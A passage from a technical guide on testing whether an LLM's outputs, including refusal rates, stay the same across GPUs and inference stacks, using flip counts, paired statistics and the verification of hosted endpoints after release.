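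Testers have to write the margin down before they see any results, or they could pick one that the results satisfy. Few people seem to do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

### Choose the inputs

The main test set should be a random sample of production traffic, or as close to one as the engineers can get. A public benchmark may understate the flip rate. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) studied two models that choose one answer from a fixed list in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. One kind of 4-bit compression changed 3.5% of the smaller model's decisions on public questions, but 8.7% on the researchers' own operational data. The larger model's rates were almost equal, at 3.2% and 3.3%, so the engineers can't correct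 a benchmark result with a standard factor.

A second set should contain prompts near the decision boundary, where flips are most likely. These prompts are easy to find if the engine reports probabilities. The smaller model assigned its top answer a probability below 70% on only 16% of the public questions, but these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the number format.

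Kübler and colleagues found unstable questions without using probabilities. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with a little random sampling, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The other 6,428 questions included 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another.

Engineers who don't yet have the production GPU can add rounding errors on purpose. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs on an ordinary CPU and randomly rounds the results of a model's arithmetic up or down. After ten or more runs, engineers can see which answers are unstable. The largest model in the paper had 341 million weights, so the method may be too slow for a model with billions. The tool also doesn't imitate the L40S's kernels, so it can help engineers choose inputs for the transfer test but can't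 show that results transfer.

The engineers should report results for the boundary set and the random sample separately. Answers to prompts chosen for being close calls will flip far more often than answers to ordinary traffic, so a 1-point margin would mean something different for them. The boundary set can't replace the random sample, because a faulty kernel can change confident answers too.

### Measure the baseline flip rate

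Before comparing the GPUs, the engineers should rerun and rebuild the engine on the A100. Kübler and colleagues show why this is necessary. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions using eight H100s, then repeated the test with at most one change at a time. The table gives the share of answers that switched between right and wrong.

| Change from the first run | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
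| None | 1.31% |
| One H100 instead of eight | 2.40% |
| Eight A100s instead of eight H100s | 2.73% |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% |

Without the first row, someone might blame the A100s for all 2.73%. Almost half as many answers flipped when nothing had changed.

One rerun may not be enough. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same server three times with the larger model in a 4-bit format and gave it the same 2,400 records each time. The first run differed from each of the others on 22 decisions, but the second and third differed from each other on only 4. They couldn't establish the cause, though the first run had compiled the model from scratch and the later two had loaded a saved copy. In FP8, restarting the same model changed no decisions. The pharmacy should therefore run each stack at least three times, in the number format it will use for customers.

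The baseline helps the engineers find the cause of a change, but the margin applies to the whole change. If the L40S engine complies with harmful requests 2 percentage points more often, customers face the same risk whether the GPU or the rebuild caused the increase.

### Compare the numbers

The engineers now run both stacks on the same inputs, with the batch sizes and load they expect in production, because outputs that match at batch size one may differ at 16.

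It makes sense to begin with the model's internal numbers, since these can reveal a problem before any answer changes. A common measure is the L2 distance between two lists of numbers, a from the A100 and b from the L40S:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

If the A100 outputs the list (3, 4) and the L40S outputs (3, 4.1), the distance between them is 0.1. Dividing by the size of the A100's list, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a relative difference of 2%. An unusually large relative difference may indicate a faulty kernel or a wrong setting. But a difference of 2% could change many answers or none, depending on the decision margins.

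Language models need an extra step. Once two replies differ by one token, the stacks are processing different texts, so any later difference in their numbers reflects the text as well as the arithmetic. Engineers avoid this with teacher forcing, in which they feed both stacks the same fixed text, such as the A100's reply. At each position, they record the probabilities each stack gives to the next token, then feed in the next token of the fixed text regardless of the stack's own choice.

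To test the decode kernels, which generate replies, the engineers have to force the tokens one at a time, as Cankaya did when comparing GPUs during decoding. Feeding in the whole text at once would use the prefill kernels instead. With teacher forcing, they can see where a reply would first change, but not whether the new reply would be harmful.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarises how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p is a token's probability on the A100 and q is its probability on the L40S, then

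KL = sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all tokens

Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. The invented example below compares the two measures for a model that can begin its reply only with "Sorry" or "Sure".

| | A100: Sorry / Sure | L40S: Sorry / Sure | KL, in nats | Total variation | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% | 0.003 | 0.04 | Changes |
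| Prompt 2 | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.037 | 0.10 | Stays the same |

The KL divergence is about 11 times higher for Prompt 2, but only Prompt 1 flips. You can't predict a flip from either measure without the decision margin. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves that the top choice can't change if its probability lead exceeds twice the total variation. For Prompt 2, the lead is 0.80 and twice the total variation is 0.20, so its top choice can't flip.

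Total variation is also easier to interpret than KL when averaged over many tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, using teacher forcing. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically about equal to the average total variation. The relationship between KL and that share varied fourfold with the model and the text, so a KL of 0.01 on one model's maths answers can't be compared directly with 0.01 on another model's conversations. The copies were altered by compression or added noise rather than a change of GPU, so the pharmacy should check the relationship on its own stacks.

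### Compare the answers and the scores

The next step is to count flips. The usual definition for language models, from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), covers only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. The pharmacy should also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because one wrong dose may be more dangerous than another.

Scores can hide nearly all of these changes. When Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed their larger model to 4 bits, it answered only six fewer of 31,275 public questions correctly. But 1,000 of its answers had changed: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

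A flip count ignores changes in confidence. Kasa and colleagues found that settings which changed almost no labels could still move some probabilities by tens of percentage points. This matters if a content filter blocks a message only when the estimated probability that it is harmful is at least 80%. If the estimate falls from 85% to 75%, "harmful" is still the most probable label, but the message gets through. The engineers should therefore compare the filter's decisions at the 80% threshold.

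### An invented example with 2,000 prompts

Suppose the pharmacy gives 2,000 harmful prompts to both engines, using greedy decoding. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | L40S refuses | L40S complies |
|---|---|---|
| A100 refuses | 1,936 | 24 |
| A100 complies | 12 | 28 |

The model refuses 1,960 prompts on the A100 and 1,948 on the L40S. The net change is 12 prompts, or 0.6 percentage points, but 36 prompts changed outcome.

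McNemar's test uses only the 36 prompts that changed, and checks whether the imbalance between the two directions of flips is larger than chance would explain. If moving to the L40S had no overall effect on the refusal rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 6.5% (p = 0.065). This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

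That doesn't show that the results transfer. A test with only ten prompts would rarely find a significant difference either, even between two very different models. To show transfer, the engineers need to rule out a change larger than their margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends calculating a confidence interval for the change and checking whether it stays within the margin. Since the pharmacy's claim covers only extra compliance, the engineers need only the upper end:

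change = (24 − 12) ÷ 2,000 = 0.6 points

standard error = √(24 + 12 − (24 − 12)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.30 points

upper bound = 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.30 ≈ 1.09 points

The standard error measures how much the change would vary between random samples of prompts, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound. The upper bound is above 1 point, so the engineers haven't shown that refusals transfer.

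Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only whether the new stack is worse. It would give p = 0.033 here, and the engineers would have to report a significant loss. They therefore need to choose the version before running the test. The L40S engine misses the margin with either version.

A statistically significant change can also fall within the margin. When Kübler and colleagues stored a 70-billion-parameter model's attention data in FP8, its score fell by a statistically significant 0.29 points. The upper bound on the loss was about 0.5 points, which would fall within a 1-point margin.

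When they changed from H100s to A100s, the average score rose by 0.14 points, with a standard error of 0.10. The same calculation gives a 90% interval from about 0.03 points lower to 0.31 points higher, with a one-sided 95% bound at each end. The average score therefore carried over within 1 point for this model and these benchmarks, even though 2.73% of the answers flipped. The benchmarks didn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

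All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. If the pharmacy's 2,000 prompts were 400 requests, each worded in five ways, the five versions would often flip together. In the worst case, the standard error would be √5 times as large and the upper bound would rise from 1.09 to about 1.7 points. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of many test questions and treated each group of six as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons when questions are grouped this way.

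### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts needed depends on the flip rate and the margin. For a one-sided margin, with no true net change, the formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate ÷ margin²

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing transfer when the stacks really have the same refusal rate. With 1.8% of prompts flipping, as in the example, and a margin of 1 point:

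n = 6.18 × 0.018 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,110 prompts

Halving the margin would require four times as many prompts. Singh also uses this formula for margins that cover changes in both directions, where it gives only about 60% power. The pharmacy would need about 1,540 prompts to show, with 80% power, that the refusal rate has neither risen nor fallen by more than 1 point.

The example test failed even with 2,000 prompts because the formula assumes that the true change is zero, and the observed change was 0.6 points. If the true change were 0.6 points, the engineers would need nearly 7,000 prompts to distinguish it from the 1-point limit, which is only 0.4 points higher. They shouldn't keep adding prompts and recalculating until the bound drops below 1 point, because each recalculation adds another chance of passing by luck. They could instead plan a larger test with new prompts.

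If no prompts flip, the standard error formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. The 3 ÷ n rule for missed deadlines also works better here. Zero flips in 2,000 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the flip rate, or 15 flips in 10,000 requests. With the pharmacy's original 200 dangerous requests, the bound would be 1.5%, so even zero flips wouldn't meet a 1-point margin. About 300 prompts without a flip would be enough.

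Splitting the results by subject creates another problem. If the engineers run a separate significance test on each of 20 independent subjects, and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this. It also calculates power and handles groups of related questions.

### When the chatbot samples its replies

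The calculations so far assume greedy decoding. With random sampling, single replies often differ by chance. If the model refuses a certain request 95% of the time on both GPUs, the chance that one reply from each will disagree is

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Using the same random seed on both stacks doesn't solve this, because once one token differs, the same random numbers can select different tokens after it.

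The engineers could instead collect 20 replies to every prompt on each GPU and compare the refusal rates. If the model refuses one prompt 19 times on the A100 and 12 times on the L40S, the difference for that prompt is 35 percentage points. They would then average the differences across all prompts. This pairs the results by prompt rather than by individual reply. They have to calculate the standard error from how much the differences vary between prompts, because 20 replies to one prompt don't count as 20 independent prompts.

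*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a useful design for testing ways to make a model cheaper to run. Kaplan collected two replies to each of 220 prompts from the unmodified model and one from each modified version, and another language model rated every reply from 1 to 7. Comparing the two unmodified replies is a null test, which checks the rating method and shows how much noise it has. The average difference in their ratings should be zero, and it was −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08).

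Kaplan also included two versions already known to be worse, to check that the method could detect a real loss. The pharmacy could do the same with a copy of its model that refuses fewer requests. If the test doesn't detect a difference between that copy and the original, finding no difference between the A100 and the L40S is very weak evidence that results transfer.

The average can depend heavily on the subject. In Kaplan's test, compressing the model to 3 bits lowered its rating by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and by 1.1 points on harder maths. A test set with too many easy questions would have made the compressed model look almost as good as the original.

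### Review the flips by hand

A grader that makes the same mistakes on both stacks may do little harm to the comparison. Kaplan points out in the paper on drift that a constant bias cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, unless the model changes only in ways the grader can't detect.

Random mistakes are worse because they look like flips. If a grader mislabels 1% of replies at random, about 2% of the prompts will appear to flip even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed, which is more than the 1.8% in the pharmacy's example. Most of the apparent refusal changes that Kadadekar reviewed by hand were errors of this kind.

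Reading 36 pairs of replies takes an afternoon at most. Two people should do it separately, without knowing which GPU produced which reply, and note how dangerous each harmful answer is. They should also read a random sample of pairs whose labels did not change, because reviewing only the flips could remove false alarms but would not find changes the software missed. For example, the software might have labelled both replies as refusals even though the L40S's reply began with an apology and then gave the dangerous dose.

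The review could reverse the result. If half the flips in each direction were grading errors, 12 flips in one direction and 6 in the other would remain. The net change would then be 0.3 points and the upper bound about 0.65, which is within the margin. So the engineers should decide before the test whether the reviewed labels will count.

Both stacks also need the same software for extracting answers from replies. When Singh changed only this step for one model, its score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was identical.

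### Trace the cause

If the test fails, or the flips clearly exceed the baseline, the engineers need to find the cause. If two things changed together, such as the inference engine and the GPU, subtracting one effect from the total doesn't reliably give the other. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that compressing their smaller model to FP8 changed 51 of 2,400 decisions when the engine stayed the same. When the engine changed as well, only 47 decisions differed from the original, so the two changes must have cancelled out on some questions.

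The engineers therefore have to change one thing at a time, starting with the cheapest checks.

| Change to make | Likely cause if the extra flips disappear |
|---|---|
| Feed identical token numbers to both stacks | Prompt template or other preparation of the input |
| Use the same decoding settings | A default setting, such as a repetition penalty |
| Run the production engine software on the A100 too | The inference engine |
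| Use batch-invariant kernels on both GPUs | Batch size |
| Run both stacks in full FP32 | Rounding |
| Rebuild the L40S engine with different kernel choices | One of the kernels in the first build |

The first check matters because the same text can reach the model as different input. Serving software often adds filler tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Kasa and colleagues found that, in some classifiers based on GPT-2, filler on the left shifted the position number of every real token. Changing the amount of filler changed the label in about one in five comparisons, including some confident ones. More precise arithmetic wouldn't have prevented this, because the position numbers themselves were different.

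Engineers should also check which kernels ran. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a version of Transformers that selected one of three implementations of one type of layer, depending on which other packages were installed, without reporting which one it used. Switching between two of them changed 10 of 2,400 decisions in the smaller model and 14 in the larger one.

If these checks don't identify the cause, the engineers can compare the stacks layer by layer. Wang and colleagues recorded the output of every layer while two set-ups computed the first token of a reply, because later tokens might already belong to different texts. For each layer, they calculated the average absolute difference between the two outputs. They then looked for layers where this difference jumped:

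jump = (difference in this layer − largest earlier difference) ÷ largest earlier difference

If the difference never exceeds 0.001 in the first 11 layers and reaches 0.004 in layer 12, the jump is 3. Wang and colleagues selected the 5% of layers with the biggest jumps. Many of these layers encoded token positions or kept the numbers at a steady size. A jump doesn't prove that a layer is faulty, because some layers produce larger numbers. The engineers can test a suspect layer by running it in higher precision and checking whether the flips disappear.

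NVIDIA's Polygraphy toolkit automates much of this work for TensorRT. It can run a model in both TensorRT and ONNX Runtime, save the outputs and compare them, including the outputs of individual layers. However, exposing a layer's output can prevent TensorRT from fusing that layer with the next one. The engine then differs from the one that failed, and the fault may disappear.

Once the engineers think they have found the cause, they should reverse the fix and check that the flips return. They then need to repeat the transfer test on new prompts, because an engine adjusted until it passes one set of 2,000 may not do as well on another.

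## Checking the production system after release

Suppose the L40S engine passes a new transfer test and the pharmacy starts using it. The result applies to the stack that the engineers tested, but that stack will soon change, even though the model's name stays the same. Somebody will update the driver or the CUDA libraries. The cloud company may add servers with a different GPU when demand rises. A colleague may change the settings of the load balancer, the program that decides which server answers each request.

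If the pharmacy bought access to a model from a hosting company, it would know even less. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a host may also alter a model in response to new jailbreaks, compress it to save money, or switch to a lighter one at busy times.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

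| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on the TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days, Sonnet 4 for about nine | Not published |
| A compiler fault in choosing tokens on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

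The routing fault worsened on 29 August, when a routine change to the load balancer sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The load balancer also tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people repeatedly got bad replies. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

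The compiler fault took longer to understand. Before sampling a token, Claude discards all but the most probable candidates, typically keeping enough that their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. The larger models run across tens of chips or more, so sorting the candidates requires combining data from several chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and by default the XLA compiler may convert some operations to FP32 for speed. Two operations could then run at different precisions and produce different results for which token was most probable, which could cause that token to drop out. The engineers added a workaround.

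In late August 2025 they rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of them. The compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, although the same code worked correctly on a CPU.

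The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic withdrew the new code between 4 and 12 September, switched to an exact method and moved some operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, and had released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise could hide a fault of this size in the pharmacy's test too. If 0.8% of the 1,000 questions went to a bad server, it would receive eight. Even if it got all eight wrong, the score would fall by about as much as it can vary by chance.

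User reports didn't point to one cause either, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancer.

Anthropic has since written evaluations that are better at telling working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating complaints. Two of the three faults existed only on TPUs, so tests on NVIDIA GPUs couldn't have found them.

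### Comparing replies from outside

A customer can't look inside a hosting company's servers, but can compare its replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. In their basic version, they asked both models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, collecting about ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each. They then counted the positions at which two replies had the same token, and averaged this similarity over many pairs:

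distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

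Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the compressed and watermarked models they tried, with a false alarm rate of 4% to 7%, close to their 5% target. Detection rates varied greatly. The test detected Llama 3.1 8B every time in a 4-bit format but only 8% of the time in INT8, barely above the false alarm rate. It was also poor at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, so an honest change of GPU would probably pass.

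In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a program can reach one hosted model) from nine companies serving Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The size of a difference doesn't show whether the replies are worse, and a different prompt template can also cause a difference.

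*AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar distance to compare which tools a model chooses when a prompt offers several.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some hosts return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with each reply. These values contain much more information than the text, but they also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

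Their method therefore compares averages. The customer sends "x", asks for a single token, and repeats this ten times for each of the two periods or services. For each candidate token, the customer calculates the absolute difference between the two groups' average log probabilities. The test statistic is the mean of these differences. The customer again shuffles the samples to see how large this statistic could be by chance.

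Chauvin and colleagues tried three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. The AUC in the table is the chance that an altered copy gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
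| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and appear to cover one sample per prompt each hour. At that rate, collecting ten new samples per prompt takes ten hours. A customer who ran a test every ten hours with a 5% false alarm rate would get about 44 false alarms a year. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. The method doesn't distinguish between new weights, a new library and a new GPU, so a customer who gets an alarm needs to run a fuller test. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned.

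### How Moonshot checks its hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether those hosts call tools at the same points as Moonshot's own service. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and records whether the model ends its reply with a tool call. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The main score combines them:

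F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kimi samples its tokens partly at random, so even the official service doesn't reproduce its decisions exactly. When Moonshot reran it, the average F1 was 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% for an earlier version, K2 0905. Moonshot set the acceptable minimums at 73% and 80%. Like a baseline flip rate, these limits account for variation between reruns, but Moonshot gives no false alarm rate for them.

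In November 2025, two of the companies hosting each model scored below the minimum F1. The lowest F1 was 50.60%, for K2 0905. The share of tool calls in the correct format varied more. For K2 0905 it ranged from about 72% to 100%, and some hosts with an acceptable F1 were near the bottom of that range.

Software can cause a low score even when the GPU is working correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2 0905 on vLLM. Only 218 tool calls succeeded at first, compared with 1,286 on the official service. The software was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply and turning some empty messages into stray code. A strict parser also discarded usable tool calls. After corrections to the model's prompt template, about 1,000 calls succeeded and the F1 score rose to 83.57%, almost as high as the official service's agreement with itself.

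Moonshot has since added more checks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six, including one that confirms the host applies the right temperature and a five-minute test of image input. Another uses competition maths problems to produce long outputs, which can expose damage from compression that short tests miss. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

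### Using numerical traces

If the operator cooperates, an inspector can compare the model's internal numbers instead of its replies. It is difficult to accept differences caused only by the GPU while still rejecting a changed model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only large activations, because rounding errors mostly affect small ones, especially where two nearly equal numbers cancel. While the model writes a reply, the server saves the 128 largest activations of the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. The inspector then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the exponents and mantissas of the resulting activations with the saved ones.

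The table gives the limits for BF16 and the most extreme results in the experiments. A dash means Ong and colleagues give no figure.

| Comparison | Exponents that differ, out of 128 | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for acceptance | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Same model on A100s and RTX 4090s | At most 20 | At most 6.3 | At most 4 |
| Same model with different attention software | At most 28 | At most 4.6 | At most 3 |
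| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 | – | – |
| Different model | At least 125 | – | – |

The method accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, which weakens this result, but the gap between honest and altered runs is wide. The method also detected a server that used BF16 when the inspector expected FP32.

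FP8 was much harder to distinguish from BF16. Ong and colleagues think telling them apart may work reliably only if both sides use the same hardware and attention software. A dishonest host could also use a small model to write the reply and the large one only to produce the trace.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of tokens as well. Their main method needs only the reply and the random seed. The inspector runs the text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers to the token scores, and measures the gap between the highest-scoring token and the one the host chose. The gap is zero if they are the same token. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from a difference between GPUs, but a gap of 3 probably has another cause.

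More than 98% of tokens usually match, so the inspector averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues collected the honest runs on A100s and H200s, using one or four GPUs. The table shows how well they could detect three faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is an AUC that counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%.

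| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a 4-bit format | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention data in FP8 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The temperature error stayed hidden because the correctly configured GPUs differed so much from each other. When the inspector used the same GPU type and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to find it. Accepting more kinds of hardware as normal therefore makes small faults harder to detect, so the pharmacy has good reason to keep a separate reference for each GPU model. A different way of combining the scores can also help detect small faults.

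Somebody also has to decide what counts as normal. Running the same Qwen model in Hugging Face Transformers changed its results about as much as storing attention data in FP8 did, so Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main honest group. For everyday use, they suggest a simpler approach in which the inspector takes one reference stack, deliberately introduces a small change, such as FP8 attention data, and treats any difference larger than the one this causes as a fault.

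A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations and can recognise 4-bit weights from just two tokens. It also works better on matching hardware. To detect FP8 attention data with an AUC of 0.999, the host had to save about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the host used an A100. TOPLOC needed 0.6 and 32 bytes per token, respectively.

The main method needs no seed with greedy decoding, so customers can use it on open-weight models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to BF16 and SiliconFlow's to FP8, the precision each company advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest company could still pass by using the full model only for greedy requests.

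### A routine for the pharmacy

The pharmacy runs its own servers, so it can start with an exact check. Besides checking its engine file against the configuration record, each server should log its GPU model and the file's hash with every reply. An engineer can then search the log for requests that went to the wrong kind of server. This search would need no statistics to find a routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

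Next, the engineers send a fixed set of test inputs, called probes, to every hardware pool (a group of servers with the same GPU model and engine). They might run 500 probes every day, some from ordinary traffic and some near the decision boundary. They should compare the answers with those from the engine that passed the transfer test, because comparing each day with the day before could miss a slow drift.

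Most probes can use greedy decoding, but some should use the production temperature to also test the code that samples tokens. The engineers should send probes at both busy and quiet times, because Anthropic's compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes. Probes contain no customer data, so the engineers can read every reply.

The alarm threshold depends on the baseline flip rate. If 1% of probes flip when nothing has changed, the engineers should expect about five flips a day. Fourteen or more would occur by chance on about 0.07% of days, or about once every four years for each pool. An alarm set at 14 flips would have about a 64% chance of detecting a fault on its first day if the fault raised the flip rate to 3%, and about a 93% chance if it raised the rate to 4%.

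These figures assume that probes flip independently, but one restart can change many answers at once. The engineers should therefore rerun the probes a few dozen times before release and check that the threshold is above the normal range. They also need a stricter rule for the most dangerous requests. If the model answers even one that it refused in the transfer test, somebody should read the reply that day. The same log can record response times and the share of replies that skipped the content filter.

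New versions should reach customers gradually. Engineers first run the probes on one updated server, then send it 1% of the traffic, and keep the old engine ready in case they need to switch back. Live traffic alone would reveal little about refusals at this stage, because if the whole service received 10,000 harmful requests a month, the new server would get only about three a day.

Some changes call for a full transfer test, which repeats the paired comparison done before release. Others need only the probes, and a full test follows if the probes trigger the alarm.

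| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New GPU model, weights or number format | Full transfer test |
| Rebuilt engine, or a new version of the inference engine, attention software or main GPU libraries | Full transfer test |
| New prompt template, sampling code or content filter | Full transfer test |
| Different number of GPUs sharing the model, or a higher limit on batch size | Full transfer test under the new load |
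| Small firmware update, or a replacement card of the same GPU model | Probes |
| New load-balancing rules | Probes through the public entrance, and a check of the log |

After a small firmware update or a card replacement, the engineers need to run only the probes, because Cankaya found that neither change altered the outputs. They should run the probes before a new card serves customers, in case the card is faulty.

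Customers and outside evaluators can run some of these checks themselves.

| Check | Operator | Customer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration record and server log | Yes | No | If the operator shares them |
| Probes for each hardware pool | Yes | Only through the public entrance | If the operator gives access to each pool |
| Model Equality Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Yes | If the service returns them | If the service returns them |
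| Kimi tool-call test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DiFR on tokens | Yes | For open weights, with greedy decoding | With the weights, and the seed if sampling |
| TOPLOC | Yes | With the weights and the saved traces | With the weights and the saved traces |

For the tool-call test, Moonshot has published half of its requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages a version that anyone can run against a host.

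Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare with, but they can use the service's own past replies as the reference. They need to collect these replies while the system is known to be working, ideally on the day it passes the acceptance test. If a later comparison shows that the service has changed, they can ask the operator which part of the stack is different.
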